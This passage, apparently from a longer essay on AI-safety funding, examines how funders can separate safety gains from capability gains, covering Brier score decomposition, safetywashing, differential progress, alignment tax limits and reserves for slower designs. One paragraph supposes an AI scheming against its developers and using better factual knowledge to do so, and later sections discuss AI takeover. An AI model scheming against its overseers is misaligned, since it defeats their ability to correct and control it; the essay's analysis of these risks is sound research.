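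Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. Three made-up cases show how they combine.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 90% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Weak model after recalibration | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Strong model | 75% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

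Recalibration improves the weak model's Brier score without making the model more capable. The strong model's score is still much better than the recalibrated weak model's, even though the strong model is as poorly calibrated as the weak model was before recalibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error separately. They accepted that the Brier score may work well for comparing methods on a single model.

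A low correlation between safety scores and capability across models doesn't show that a particular safety method leaves capability unchanged. Even if resistance to harmful requests is uncorrelated with capability, a training method could improve both, for example by teaching a model to read every request more carefully. To measure a method's effect on capability, researchers have to test the same model with and without it.

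These correlations also don't show that the competitiveness requirement steered anyone toward capability gains. Larger models may do better on a safety benchmark simply because they understand its questions. Ren and colleagues offered three explanations for safetywashing: people assume that work by safety teams is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. All three could happen even if nobody cared whether safety methods were competitive. A funder could test the requirement's effect directly by randomly assigning applications to two groups of reviewers, telling only one group to consider competitiveness, and later comparing how the methods each group chose affected model performance.

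### Progress along a trend and above it

Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot of image-recognition models suggests a way to separate safety gains from capability gains. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better. The detection score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary image, so guessing gives 50%. A line through the plot gives the score expected at each level of accuracy. Suppose each additional point of accuracy raises the expected detection score by 0.4 points.

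| System | Accuracy | Detection | Detection expected from the trend | Differential progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Larger model | 80% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Original model with a new detector | 70% | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Larger model with the new detector | 80% | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

The larger model and the new detector each raise detection to 82%, but only the detector's improvement exceeds what greater accuracy would have produced.

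The trend depends on which models are in the plot, and it moves as developers adopt new methods. If every developer used the new detector, the line would rise by 4 points and the detector would no longer count as progress above it. Ren and colleagues concluded from such shifts that once a widely used technique makes a safety property improve with scale, researchers can move to problems that larger models will not solve. But the property may still improve too little. On the trend in the table, even perfect accuracy would bring detection only to 90%, too low for a hospital that needs 95%.

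### When greater capability is itself a safety gain

These measurements assume that people can agree on what counts as safety. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "AI alignment" for goals that can conflict. Some want a system that reliably does its task, others want to avoid social harms such as misinformation, and still others want to prevent AI from taking control. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms a system causes because it is bad at something (incompetence) from harms it causes by putting a strong ability to bad use (misdirected competence).

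Reducing a model's tendency to make up facts can make it safer in one respect and may make it more dangerous in another. A more accurate model is safer for patients who might follow bad medical advice, and for that purpose the gain in general capability is the point of the work. But if an AI schemes against its developers, a better grasp of the facts may help it do so. Work to reduce flattery could have the same two effects, since a model may need better knowledge to correct its users and could also use that knowledge to understand its own situation.

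Jha and colleagues argued from examples and left the question of how often reducing false statements strengthens abilities useful for deception to future experiments. They also granted that some work, such as filtering training data, could serve several goals with little loss of performance. Their distinction means that a funder must say which harm it wants to prevent before it can define a capabilities externality. For harms from incompetence, subtracting the gain that came from greater capability would remove part of the benefit the funder is paying for, but for a takeover by AI, the same gain may increase the risk.

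### Reporting both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure how a method affects both its safety goal and performance on tests of general ability, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores. Ren and colleagues wanted anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities. Both practices would make it harder to present capability gains as purely safety gains.

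A researcher could still choose tests that don't show the gain, such as the reading tests on which InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. Safety scores can mislead too. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe catches them all and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

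F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those models can distinguish some safe records from unsafe ones and the program cannot. AgentHarm has a different weakness. Its score depends on how much of each harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best score among 18 models.

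Ren and colleagues doubted that voluntary reporting rules would last. BBQ's creators included the questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety. In research on distorted images, early measures accounted for general accuracy, but later researchers stopped using them. Ren and colleagues therefore preferred benchmarks that exclude capability by design, such as calibration error, which leaves out the accuracy term. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities that took *Safetywashing* as a model, calls for standards on reporting which version of a model researchers tested and how they drew out its abilities. Without those details, nobody can check whether a capability test was fair.

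Funders could require such reports, but at least one large programme did not list them among its criteria. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60. It screened applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria mentions capability gains, though a reviewer might consider them under relevance.

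### Paying only for differential progress

A stricter rule for limiting capability gains is to fund only differential progress. Christiano, who made the best-known case for competitive safety methods, set this condition in *Funding for alignment research* (2017) for about $120,000 in grants to independent researchers.

Such a rule can change which project a funder prefers. Suppose ordinary AI progress brings 0.4 points of safety for each point of performance, and a funder must choose between a filter and a new training method.

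| | Filter | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Change in performance | 0 | +10 |
| Total safety gain | 5 | 7 |
| Safety gain above the trend | 5 | 3 |
| Chance that developers use it | 60% | 80% |
| Expected total gain | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Expected gain above the trend | 3.0 | 2.4 |

A funder who counts the total safety gain chooses the training method, while one who counts only the safety gain above the trend chooses the filter. Both consider how likely each method is to be used, so a funder can judge research by its chance of adoption without paying for capability. The training method's performance gain still makes adoption more likely, but the second funder doesn't also count it as safety.

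The rule's weak point is that it relies on a forecast. Christiano asked for applications of less than a page and planned to judge them himself, without a set measurement. One topic he suggested was how few human ratings an AI needs to learn a task. Progress on that would make safety training cheaper, but it could also make reinforcement learning cheaper for everyone. An applicant can describe such a project as mostly about safety, and the funder has little to check that claim against. The rule also allows large capability gains as long as the safety gains are larger.

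In his call, which he later marked as closed, Christiano offered to value each project in hindsight and buy part of the credit for it, which could reduce the reliance on forecasts. In his example, a researcher receives $60,000, produces work he values at $300,000 and sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000, which pays for more research. A funder could adapt this by subtracting an estimate of the harm from faster AI progress. If the harm came to $100,000, the same share would be worth $60,000. Researchers would then have a reason to avoid capability gains, although estimates of that harm can differ widely even after the work is done, as in the argument over RLHF.

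### Judging the finished cost

A funder who cares about adoption can ask what a method will cost developers to use, rather than what its prototype costs. This avoids rejecting a method like Anthropic's classifiers, which started out expensive. It also allows research to begin early. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of the decisions critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. If researchers wait until a method is cheap, developers may have already settled on a design that cannot include it.

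But any applicant whose prototype uses a lot of extra computation can promise to reduce it later. A funder could ask applicants to explain how they will do this and release the money in stages. For example, a project with a computing overhead of 50% might receive its next payment only after reducing it to 25%, or after showing by experiment that part of the computation is unnecessary. The funder would also have to measure the overhead on a fixed model, so that researchers could not offset it by improving the model.

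UK AISI used a looser version of this approach when it asked shortlisted applicants to sharpen their theory of change (their account of how the work would lead to a benefit). An applicant can explain who would use a method and why without having a cheap prototype.

### Accepting a stated tax

A funder could also announce the largest alignment tax it will accept, say 10%. This would allow methods that a limit of zero excludes, and researchers would not need to seek a performance gain to be sure of qualifying. Neither Christiano's call nor UK AISI's published criteria gave such a figure.

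A single limit encourages researchers to choose tests on which their method does well, or to leave out costs such as human review. Losses that each fall within the limit can also add up to more than the funder intended. If a developer adopts five methods that each take away 5% of the remaining performance, it keeps 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of its original performance. The funder would need a limit for the whole system as well as for each method.

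How high the limit should be depends partly on what alignment research has to achieve. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a weaker standard than Christiano's. People meet it if they build superintelligent AI agents, avoid a harmful AI takeover, and can obtain the main benefits of superintelligence, with a significant part coming from those agents. They do not also have to match the most reckless actors. An aligned system that always takes twice as long as a dangerous one to find a new medicine could meet this standard but would fail Christiano's. A funder who shares Carlsmith's view can base the limit on what a careful developer would accept.

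One reader of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* on LessWrong asked what would stop someone else from building a "wild" superintelligence after the first developer built a tame one. Another argued that if rivals can make themselves more intelligent and hide what they're doing, the most vicious will eventually win. These are good reasons to think a solution in Carlsmith's sense wouldn't be enough to keep the world safe. But a safety method may not have to match its most dangerous rival, because governments might restrain that rival instead. The first reader thought this would amount to taking over the world. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many reckless developers there will be and how hard it will be to stop them. If restraint is likely to fail, even a 10% tax could be too high.

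### Reserving money for slower designs

None of these rules guarantees a place for a design whose tax is large or unknown. A funder could set aside part of its budget for such designs and exempt them from any test of their tax. LawZero's donors did something similar on a larger scale by funding an organisation devoted to one design.

The main risk of a reserve is that applicants will present a method as safe because it is slow. To prevent this, the funder could require each applicant to name a specific failure that the design should prevent and to test the design against an ordinary system. A reserve also does not by itself limit capability gains. The model trained with MONA wrote better programs than the ordinarily trained model, and ARIA expected AI companies to use its tools for training. A funder worried about such gains would have to apply the reporting rule to the reserve too.

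The reserve also has to still apply when plans change. ARIA kept the money from its cancelled grant within the programme, but a binding reserve would have required it to spend that money on another slower design. The reserve must be large enough to fund development as well as trials. In the earlier example of ten untested designs, a funder that reserved 10 of its 100 units could pay for every trial but could not afford to develop any design that passed.
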